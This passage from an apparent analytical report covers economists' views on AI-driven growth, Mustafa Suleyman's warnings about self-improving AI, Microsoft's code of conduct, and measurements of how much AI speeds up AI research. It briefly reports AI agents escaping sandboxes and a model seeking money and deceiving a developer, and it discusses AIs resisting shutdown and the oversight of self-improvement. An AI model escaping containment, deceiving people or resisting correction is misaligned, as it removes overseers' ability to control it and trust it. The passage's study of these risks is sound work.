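People's starting points may therefore matter as much as their views on AI. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that this is why the two groups still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to agree. Someone who starts from 150 years of steady growth will need much more evidence to expect 20 percent growth than someone who starts from 10,000 years of acceleration.

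### The tasks AI can't do

Many economists doubt that growth will explode because the economy needs tasks that AI may not be able to do. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) explains the problem using what economists call the Baumol effect. When one part of the economy becomes much more productive, its goods become cheap and people spend a larger share of their money on everything else. Farming is already so productive that doubling its productivity again would barely raise GDP.

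Suppose productivity in one sector grows by 50 percent a year, everything else improves by 1 percent, and the fast sector accounts for 10 percent of spending. Overall growth is

0.10 × 50 + 0.90 × 1 = 5.9 percent

If falling prices then reduce the fast sector to 2 percent of spending, overall growth is

0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.98 percent

The fast sector is still improving at the same rate, but growth is back to about 2 percent. This may explain better than slow adoption why Karpathy couldn't find the effect of computers in GDP.

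The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They show that growth can remain steady even when machines do nearly all tasks, because the remaining tasks limit it. The same bottleneck can prevent an explosion in ideas.

How much this matters depends on how many tasks remain and how well the economy can make do with less of them. In a simple model, AI takes over a fraction f of all tasks at almost no cost, and the people who used to do them move to the other tasks. If the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, output rises to 1/(1 − f) times its old level. If plentiful tasks can partly make up for scarce ones, output rises to 1/(1 − f)² times its old level under one standard assumption. The table shows how much annual growth this adds if the change takes 20 years.

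| Share of tasks that AI takes over | Output with fixed proportions | Extra growth per year | Output with some substitution | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.1% | 1.6 times | 2.3% |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.8% | 2 times | 3.6% |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% | 4 times | 7.2% |
| 75% | 4 times | 7.2% | 16 times | 15% |

Karpathy guessed that work people could do entirely from home makes up 10 to 20 percent of the economy. If AI took over 20 percent, growth would rise from 2 percent to between 3 and 4 percent for two decades. Thezvi asked a chatbot for workforce figures and roughly estimated that knowledge work, including the knowledge part of mixed jobs, produces about 75 percent of economic value. If AI took over that share, growth would reach 9 to 17 percent. Both shares are guesses, but the choice between them matters more than Karpathy and Patel's points about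 the Industrial Revolution.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* uses a much larger model, GATE, which also includes investment. With its standard settings, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, although growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent. The result depends heavily on how strongly the remaining tasks limit the gains from the automated ones. In the Asterisk debate, Clancy warned that a model's simplifications become riskier the further it is applied from the conditions it was meant to explain, and 20 percent growth is very far from those conditions.

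Models based on past automation can mislead in the other direction. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey points out that one such model assumes innovation improves every task in the same way. In practice, a task that held up the whole economy would be extremely valuable to automate, so companies would concentrate on it. Coey also suggests that the model include AI's ability to improve itself.

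In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas accept that growth theory permits an explosion, because a shortage of workers no longer limits growth if machines can replace them. But they think double-digit growth is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, because it needs several things to happen together. AI must automate work quickly throughout the economy, and people must keep spending heavily on what it automates. The extra output must have customers, and companies must be willing to invest in producing it. AI must also speed up research enormously without causing cyber incidents that destroy much of the gain. Moll and Imas have bet that US output per person won't grow by 15 percent or more in any year through 2033.

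Their position only partly supports Karpathy's. They consider annual growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, which would double the economy in roughly 15 years, while 2 percent would make it about a third larger over the same period. They also think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, and doubt only that it will raise GDP as quickly as many people at AI companies expect.

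### AI and GDP in 2026

In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman, who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated the AI boom's effect on the US economy so far. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one that had no boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending on data centres and their equipment had reached 1.3 percent of GDP. But about 1 percentage point of that went on imports, which don't add to US GDP, so the spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Higher share prices also encouraged people to spend more, and the two effects together raised GDP by about 0.6 percent.

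These small numbers fit Karpathy's forecast but are a poor test of it, because Furman estimated the effect of spending on buildings, chips and shares and left out any productivity gains from using AI. He believes that AI is beginning to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but most of the change seems to have begun before companies used generative AI, and most companies still use AI lightly or not at all. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports his view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies began to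 benefit from earlier investment.

Brynjolfsson's argument relies on the "productivity J-curve", a term he and two colleagues use for a pattern described on the New York Fed's blog, *Liberty Street Economics* (2026). When companies adopt a major new technology, they first spend time and money on training staff and reorganising work. Statisticians count much of this as a cost rather than an investment, so measured productivity can stagnate or fall even while the technology improves. It rises later, when the new methods start to produce results. This is a sensible reason not to read too much into weak productivity figures, but it doesn't make them evidence of a coming boom.

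A change inside AI research would be even harder to find. The 20 improvements that Karpathy's agent found in March 2026 also cut the training time of a larger model by 11 percent, according to Fortune. If a company spent that saving on training a slightly better model, its total spending wouldn't change. National accounts count in-house research as investment but value it mainly by its cost, so they may not show a large increase in what researchers discover with the same budget.

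The effect on GDP would come later, after the company had released the better model and customers had used it to produce more. Trammell (2025) adds in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that economists can't tell from theory alone how much even full automation would raise measured growth once people start buying new kinds of goods.

On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok to expect significant, rapid change. Introducing the speech in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) wrote that the early stages of the singularity had evidently begun. His evidence was that AI now works at the frontier of science, sometimes on its own, so an economy still growing at 2 percent a year wouldn't prove him wrong.

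## A company case: Suleyman's warnings against self-improving AI

The people who run AI laboratories, including Mustafa Suleyman, would be the first to notice if AI research sped up a great deal, because economic statistics would show it late. In 2023 Suleyman saw no evidence that an intelligence explosion was coming. He later said that Microsoft was pursuing AI that improves AI, and by November 2026 such AI made him "really, really nervous".

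### No evidence in 2023

In September 2023 Suleyman was promoting his book *The Coming Wave* and running Inflection AI, the start-up that made the chatbot Pi. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he didn't see "any evidence that we're on a trajectory" where companies would have to slow down because of a "runaway intelligence explosion". He said he didn't share the view that a model might escape, deceive its makers and seek more resources simply because it had become capable enough. He called that idea anthropomorphism and a distraction.

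He also thought it had been bad politics. For years he had tried to interest officials in the dangers of AI, and he found that "the obsession with superintelligence" put them off. People who barely knew of AGI had heard that an AI might turn everything into paperclips, and they decided the subject was not for them. Officials paid more attention when he talked about criminals and hostile groups misusing AI. This resembles Ng's complaint about attention, but Suleyman thought the problem was over by 2023, because anyone could try a chatbot, imagine one a hundred times better and make up their own mind.

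His denial was weaker than it sounds. He put the danger about a decade away, and explained that by ten years he only meant the medium term. He gave "a nontrivial percentage" to some kind of existential threat within that time. He also named two capabilities that could bring the date forward. One was autonomy, where a model sets its own goals and uses tools without human oversight. The other was recursive self-improvement, by which he meant models designed "to update their own code, to retrain themselves, and produce fresh weights". (Weights are a network's parameters.)

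Suleyman said Inflection was working on neither capability because its product could succeed without them. He added that if the time came to step back from these capabilities, he would, and "we should."

### Humanist superintelligence

Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024. The company's contract with OpenAI barred it from doing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train, according to Fortune (2025). A revised contract removed these limits, and on 6 November 2025 Suleyman announced a superintelligence team that he would lead.

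In his essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Suleyman says his superintelligence team will build very advanced AI that always serves people, has limited autonomy and mostly specialises in particular fields. He contrasts this with "an unbounded and unlimited entity". In a version for Project Syndicate, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he rejects a system that can "endlessly improve and run away with itself". The same month, he called artificial superintelligence an "anti-goal" on the Silicon Valley Girl podcast and said it would be "very hard to contain", according to Briefly's *Microsoft AI CEO calls artificial superintelligence an 'anti-goal'*. Because he leads a superintelligence team, these statements are consistent with his work only if he means the unlimited kind.

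Self-improvement is central to Suleyman's case for limits. He expects a superintelligence to be good at learning how to learn, so it would probably keep improving. Its makers would have to contain it and align it with human interests "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity". Every other laboratory, start-up and government would have to do the same, and he writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring explanation of how they could. A rough calculation supports his concern. If 20 developers each had an independent 1 percent chance per year of losing control of such a system, the chance of at least one losing control would be 18 percent in the first year and 87 percent over ten years.

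Suleyman's remedy is to build specialised systems, which he thinks are easier to contain and align. His example is medical diagnosis, where he says Microsoft's system solves 85 percent of a set of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while doctors solve about 20 percent.

An AI that only diagnoses illness may well be safer than one that can do everything. But AI research is also a specialised field, and a system that was superhuman at it and hopeless at everything else would be enough to start an intelligence explosion. Specialisation therefore protects against one only if no system is allowed to specialise in AI research, and the essay doesn't rule that out.

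On the day Suleyman published the essay, he said that performance gains "will come from recursive self-improvement" and that Microsoft was pursuing it too, "and we should", according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*. In 2023 he had used the same term in talking about stepping back from it when the time came. He described himself and his colleagues as "accelerationists" who wanted technology to advance as fast as possible, though not without constraints. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that he told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

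### The silicon species

Suleyman's warnings became much stronger in September 2026. Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026) reports that he published a personal essay criticising Anthropic for treating AI like an ethical human, which he said could make the technology impossible to control. Constantin reports that he insisted "AIs are not conscious" and wrote that "we must not sleepwalk". The headline of TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* quotes his call for an "urgent public debate" and his fear of a "catastrophic threat to human civilization".

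According to Hunt (2026), in *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species*, he also told the BBC that AI could evolve into a "silicon species" that competes with humans if it is not properly managed. Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a ‘New Silicon Species’, Says Mustafa Suleyman* (2026) explains that such systems could behave more like a new form of digital intelligence than traditional software.

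LeCun says the opposite, that AI will not be a species that competes with people. But both men think AI gets its aims from the people who build it. LeCun trusts builders to leave out dangerous aims, while Suleyman fears that some are putting them in by training AI to act like a person with a conscience. He presumably worries that an AI acting on its own moral judgment might disobey people, or resist being switched off, when it thought they were wrong.

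That danger doesn't require self-improvement, but Suleyman returned to the subject of self-improvement in November. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reported that he had called AI improving AI a dangerous capability.

### Reasons for the change

Suleyman's tone has changed more than his view of what is possible. In 2023 he already thought that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous. He has since changed his mind about how soon superintelligence could arrive and whether his own company should work on self-improvement.

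He has briefly attributed the change in timing to rapid progress. In the November 2025 essay he called the rate of progress "eye-watering" and wrote that reasoning models had taken the field past "an inflection point on the journey towards superintelligence". By June 2026 he was saying that superintelligence was near. His change of mind is respectable, because he had said that he saw no evidence, had never held the ten-year figure firmly, and the models then improved very quickly.

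But in 2023 he had also dismissed the danger of a model that got out of its box, deceived people and sought resources, which he thought was the wrong thing to imagine. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandboxes, and Claude Mythos 5 looked for money and deceived a real software developer. The incidents don't contradict him outright, because these systems were agents with the autonomy he had warned about, but they do show that the people he considered distracted were worrying about a real danger.

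His reason for pursuing self-improvement is that it will make models perform better. That may explain why Inflection could avoid it and Microsoft couldn't, since a friendly chatbot doesn't have to match the best models. But every AI company has this reason, including the ones he thinks are reckless. It also doesn't explain how the work can be done safely, which he would need to show if the danger is as great as he says.

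### Supervised self-improvement

Suleyman could be using "self-improvement" for two different things. He may favour letting AI improve AI when people approve each round, while warning against a loop that runs without them. Axios gives some support for this reading, because its example of a hard trade-off for Microsoft is deciding when and how to let AI systems learn on their own. Suleyman said of the trade-off, "It's a difficult one to manage."

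The distinction makes his statements consistent, but how much safety it provides depends on the supervision. In the simple model of returns to research, with r at 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, each later doubling takes about 30 percent less time than the one before. Suppose people stop all work after every doubling to examine the new system.

| Length of each review | Time for ten doublings, including reviews | Upper limit on growth per year |
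|---|---|---|
| No review | 40 months | None |
| One month | 50 months | 4,096-fold |
| Three months | 70 months | 16-fold |
| Six months | 100 months | 4-fold |

A review of any fixed length rules out the infinite growth in the top row, because each doubling must take at least as long as its review. But with one-month reviews, the time per doubling could still fall from a year to just over a month. That would be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, even with people supervising it throughout.

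The reviewers must also be able to recognise a dangerous system and have the authority to reject it. If they rely on tests and summaries written by AI, they may not learn much even from a long review. For "supervised" to mean something, Microsoft would need to say how long people will examine each new system, what they will look for and who can stop the work.

### Microsoft's code and policy

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft released a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which addresses part of this, and invited public comments for six weeks. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, the 37-page draft is expected to guide model development from 2027. It applies to the MAI models, which Microsoft trains itself.

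Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, describes its main rules on human control:

- A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown.
- It must not hide information from human auditors or obscure the record of its actions.
- When it works on its own, it must have an agreed stopping condition. After that point it may not continue or restart until somebody authorises it again.
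- It should use only the access to computer systems that it needs.
- Files, web pages and other AI systems have no authority to give it instructions unless somebody grants it.
- It must fail at its task if success would mean a meaningful violation of the code.

The code ranks above the wishes of the businesses that deploy a model, and those businesses rank above their users. Microsoft therefore makes the most important decisions in advance.

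The rule about stopping is the closest of these to a definition of supervised self-improvement. An MAI model testing new training methods would have to stop at the agreed point and wait for permission to continue. But the rule doesn't limit how far away that point can be, or require anyone to examine the results before giving permission. A researcher could authorise an agent to spend six months designing its successor, then renew the authorisation without checking the work. These clauses govern how a model behaves on a task, and they don't stop Microsoft from assigning it to improve AI.

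The code also doesn't apply to other companies' models merely because Microsoft uses or hosts them, so Microsoft could speed up its research with an outside model that the code doesn't cover. Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and not a guarantee of how its models perform today. When it published the draft, it wasn't yet using the code to train its models, and it planned to release a revised version towards the end of the year.

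Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025, is more relevant to an intelligence explosion because it covers the company's own decisions. In it, Microsoft said it would track three dangerous capabilities: help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, and advanced autonomy, which includes the ability to do AI research. If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot reduce enough, it promises to pause development and deployment until it can. In principle, a model that was too good at AI research could trigger a pause. But Microsoft's own executives decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and a pause would stop some of the company's most valuable work.

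Anthropic, whose training methods Suleyman considers dangerous, has a more definite rule, which is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research. The wait is short, but the rule specifies when the work must stop and for how long.

Outsiders can check some of Microsoft's promises. Anyone with access to an MAI agent can tell it to stop and see whether it does. Hennis considers the code specific enough to test this way, though he advises companies to treat it as evidence about the models, not as a control. In a list of voluntary commitments (Microsoft, 2023), the company promised that independent experts would test its new, highly capable models for dangerous capabilities before release. It would then share summaries with "key stakeholders", as far as safety and security allowed.

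Testing before release makes sense if the danger comes from customers, but may be too late for self-improvement, because a company can use a model for its own research months before anyone outside sees it. An auditor would have to look at how Microsoft uses its unreleased models, how much of the research they do and who authorises it.

Suleyman knows how hard it is to give outsiders this kind of access. At Google he spent two years helping to set up an ethics board with nine independent members. They had no legal power to block a technology and depended on what the company showed them. The board collapsed within about a week, after protests over one member's remarks about gay and transgender people. "Naturally, power doesn't want that," he told 80,000 Hours about outside oversight. He suggested hiring the consultants who test companies' computer security, since they can keep a company's secrets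 and still say publicly whether it meets a standard. In a December 2025 interview with Bloomberg he called for independent audits and said that Microsoft would withhold superintelligence until it could prove control, according to Particle's *Mustafa Suleyman Sets ‘Humanist Superintelligence’ Red Lines*. Without an outside auditor, Microsoft itself would decide whether it had proved control.

### Rivals that don't hold back

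Even perfect restraint at Microsoft might achieve little. If Microsoft adopted the three-month reviews in the table and a competitor had none, the competitor would finish its tenth doubling as Microsoft was finishing its fourth. The competitor would then be a thousand times as capable as at the start, and Microsoft 16 times. These assumptions favour the competitor, since r might be well below 2, but the example shows why a company might be tempted to shorten its reviews.

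In the 2025 essay, Suleyman admits there is a "collective action problem", in which less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely. He says companies and governments must coordinate, and that being open about his own plans is a start.

Suleyman gave a different answer in 2023, when Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked whether his company, Inflection, was speeding up the race he warned about. He said that commercial and political incentives were so strong that his staying out "certainly doesn't reduce the likelihood that these models get developed". He said he could influence the rules by taking part, and Inflection had just joined six other companies in making voluntary safety commitments at the White House.

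This is a fair defence of building ordinary chatbots, but it undermines his promise to step back later, because if one company's absence makes no difference, its restraint won't make much either. His position makes more sense if governments can require every developer to stop at the same point. He told 80,000 Hours that he had long supported regulation, and his position seems to depend on it more now that he expects superintelligence soon.

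### Caution as a selling point

Microsoft also has a commercial reason to sound careful. In the Bloomberg interview, part of which Movistar Plus+ (2025) reproduces, Suleyman said that most large American companies trust Microsoft with their email and operating systems because it has been careful, and that "setting out a vision of humanist superintelligence is part of that program". Microsoft has since used the word "humanist" for its code and for a magazine, *The Humanist Review*. In November 2026 the magazine published *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), a conversation between Suleyman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

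Suleyman's criticism of Anthropic also helps Microsoft, since the two companies compete. In September he said on Nilay Patel's podcast that the threats from AI were real and that Anthropic was making things worse, according to The Verge's *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real*. When he announced the superintelligence team in November 2025, he expected it to need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models, so Microsoft gave up little by promising not to release something it couldn't yet build.

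Abhijith M B accuses Microsoft of failing to slow down while its AI chief warns of the dangers, and points out that it is putting AI agents into Windows 11. That is in tension with a general call for caution, but it has less to do with self-improvement, because an agent that helps people use their computers isn't doing AI research. Suleyman's statement to Axios is better evidence against him.

Some readers think Suleyman is sincere. A LessWrong post that shares his essay under the title *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* anticipates the charge of "safety washing" but describes the essay as an honest attempt to grapple with the future. The essay does admit, against the company's marketing interests, that nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of what the company hopes to build.

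Suleyman dealt with a similar suspicion in 2023, when he argued against releasing the most powerful future models as open source. He agreed that he had "a total conflict of interest", because such limits would protect companies like his. He still believed he was right, and hoped that people without a company to protect would make the same argument. That is a reasonable answer, but actions that require a company to give something up, such as Anthropic's delay in pre-training its next model, should still count for more than warnings.

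### Where self-improvement begins

A limit on self-improvement also needs a definition of what counts as self-improvement. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. In 2023 Suleyman pictured a model that rewrites its own code and retrains itself, but AI companies can get much of the same effect without building one.

Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic's engineers adopt. Karpathy's agent went further by running its own experiments on a small model. A later agent might choose which ideas to test on a large model and start the training runs itself, within a budget that a person had approved. Each step leaves people with a little less to do, and it is hard to say when AI assistance becomes self-improvement. Suleyman's 2023 definition applies most clearly to a model that retrains itself without anyone's approval, but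 research might be moving nearly as fast before then.

Microsoft has the same difficulty with its own products. It offers a coding model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, in its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot. If the people who build MAI models use it, Microsoft's AI is already helping to make better AI. The company could hardly ban that without taking an ordinary programming tool away from them.

Suleyman admits that the trade-off is difficult to manage, but this leaves open where the boundary should be. It might be easier to base a limit on results. For example, a company could agree to stop and call in outside reviewers once AI had doubled the speed of the company's research, whichever tasks the AI was doing. The company would need a reliable way to measure that speed.

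## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

People have tried to measure how much AI speeds up AI research by counting code, timing programmers, setting AI research tasks and tracking how fast new models improve. The results range from a 19 percent slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. For example, a company can write eight times as much code without making discoveries eight times as fast.

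### Why more code is not proportionally more progress

*When AI builds itself*, a 2026 Anthropic report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, gives the most detailed figures from inside a laboratory. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic adopted until early 2025, and more than 80 percent by May 2026. By then, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

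One reason is that some of the extra code is worth less. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid someone to do that for four years, so the fixes were useful but didn't really save four years of work.

The other reason is that engineers do more than write code. Suppose AI makes 80 percent of the work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 20 days for the unchanged part and 8 days for everything else, so the whole goes

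1 / (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6 times faster

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table applies it to other cases.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI does it 10 times faster | AI does it 100 times faster | AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

At 80 percent, making AI another ten times faster adds little. Extending it to 95 percent of the work nearly doubles the overall speed.

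Anthropic has already run into Amdahl's law, because its engineers couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it. Claude now checks every proposed change as well. When Anthropic tested these checks on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's website.

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa published a calculation on METR's website of what eight times as much code would mean if the new code were as good as the old. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. A standard economic formula then gives

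8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

so each researcher gets 2.8 times as much done. Kwa's other formulas give between 2.3 and 2.9. If code couldn't make up for other work at all, the output of useful code could at most double, as one reader pointed out, because the other half of the job would hold it back. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions. He also left out any help that AI gives with tasks besides coding, which would raise the figure.

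### Trials of programmers' productivity

Anthropic also polled 130 of its research employees in March 2026, and the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt asked how Anthropic had worded the question and how long people had spent answering it. His own low-confidence guess was about 1.55 times. In May METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey on similar grounds, including its small sample.

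METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In a trial it ran in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the developers thought afterwards that AI had cut their time by about 20 percent.

They believed they had worked 1.25 times as fast, but they had actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their real gain would be about 2.7-fold rather than fourfold, which is close to Kwa's result. There is no particular reason to expect the same error in both groups, but the example shows that the real gain could still be large even if the staff overestimated it substantially.

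METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR published these results in February 2026:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. The trial therefore probably missed the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI.

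The trials provide little evidence about AI companies in late 2026. They tested open-source developers, mostly with tools from before December 2025, when Karpathy says agents began to work. In a new trial, it would also be hard to time people who run several agents at once. In a survey that METR reported in May, people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

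### Research tasks and automated experiments

Benchmarks avoid the problem of self-reports by giving AI and people the same research tasks. In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, which compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven research engineering tasks. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours per task, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours, because they made better use of the extra time.

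AI has improved a great deal since then. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic, models scored about 20 percent in 2024 and nearly full marks 15 months later. Anthropic also gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much the original code can be improved, so the result doesn't mean a real model could be trained 52 times as fast.

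Karpathy's March 2026 experiment is more realistic because it started from code he had already tuned by hand. His agent changed the code, trained a small model for five minutes, kept the change if the model predicted text better, and tried again. In about two days, it found 20 improvements that cut a larger model's training time by 11 percent.

Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency across the whole field grows sixfold a year, and at that rate an improvement of this size takes a little over three weeks. Karpathy's agent made it in two days of unattended work, which is impressive. But Karpathy is one person with a small project, and large companies have presumably already made most of the easy improvements to their own models. His agent might also find much less in its next two days.

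Besides tuning code, AI agents can design experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a group of agents to find out how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result didn't carry over cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells.

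People are still better than AI at choosing research problems and directions. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked various Claude models what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Opus 4.5's answer better than the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' answers better only about 20 percent of the time.

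This is some of the best evidence on whether models can develop the research taste Sutskever described. The models are still much worse than researchers at their best, but they are improving without any publicly known new principle of learning. Favaro and Clark add that large breakthroughs in AI are years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If they are right, AI could speed up research a lot before anyone finds the idea Sutskever thinks is missing.

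### The outside assessment of Anthropic

All these studies measure parts of the work, but not whether better AI is making AI itself improve faster, which is the important question for an intelligence explosion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look outsiders have had at this.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

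Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

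METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. The scores come from tasks with clear instructions and answers, and METR is unsure how well they reflect broader abilities. But the result surprised even some experts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

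The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as before, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic put the speed-up just below two and said it might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

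Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks that the company has now passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also explains why doubling the pace of progress requires much more than a doubling of researchers' speed:

1. AI gets better through more training computation and through better algorithms. Researchers speed up only the algorithms, which must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
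2. Finding better algorithms takes computers for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the necessary speed-up may be about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times, which fits, but the code figures from spring 2026 suggest a much smaller effect. The next table starts with Kwa's result and reverses Cotra's first two steps, assuming that better algorithms normally account for half to two-thirds of progress.

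| Quantity | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 |
| Work done per researcher | 2.8 |
| Improvement of algorithms | 1.7 |
| Improvement of AI models | 1.3 to 1.5 |

This is below METR's central estimate of 1.9. AI's help may have grown since the spring, AI may speed up the rest of the work as much as it speeds up coding, or something else may explain part of the acceleration.

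Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, suggests the computers that Anthropic uses for experiments, which are separate from the computation that goes into training its finished models. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more computers to test them on. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental computing^0.45

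If both inputs triple, progress triples too, but tripling labour alone would make it only 1.8 times as fast, which is less than half of the increase. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI caused less than 50 percent of the acceleration, whereas METR guessed about 80 percent. He may well be right about the direct effect. But if Anthropic bought the extra computers because AI had made them more useful, AI still helped cause the whole acceleration.

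The METR finding most relevant to Sutskever is that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life". So current methods were probably enough to help double the pace of progress at one company, but nobody has shown that they are enough for AI to take over the research entirely.

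### Returns to research and the supply of computers

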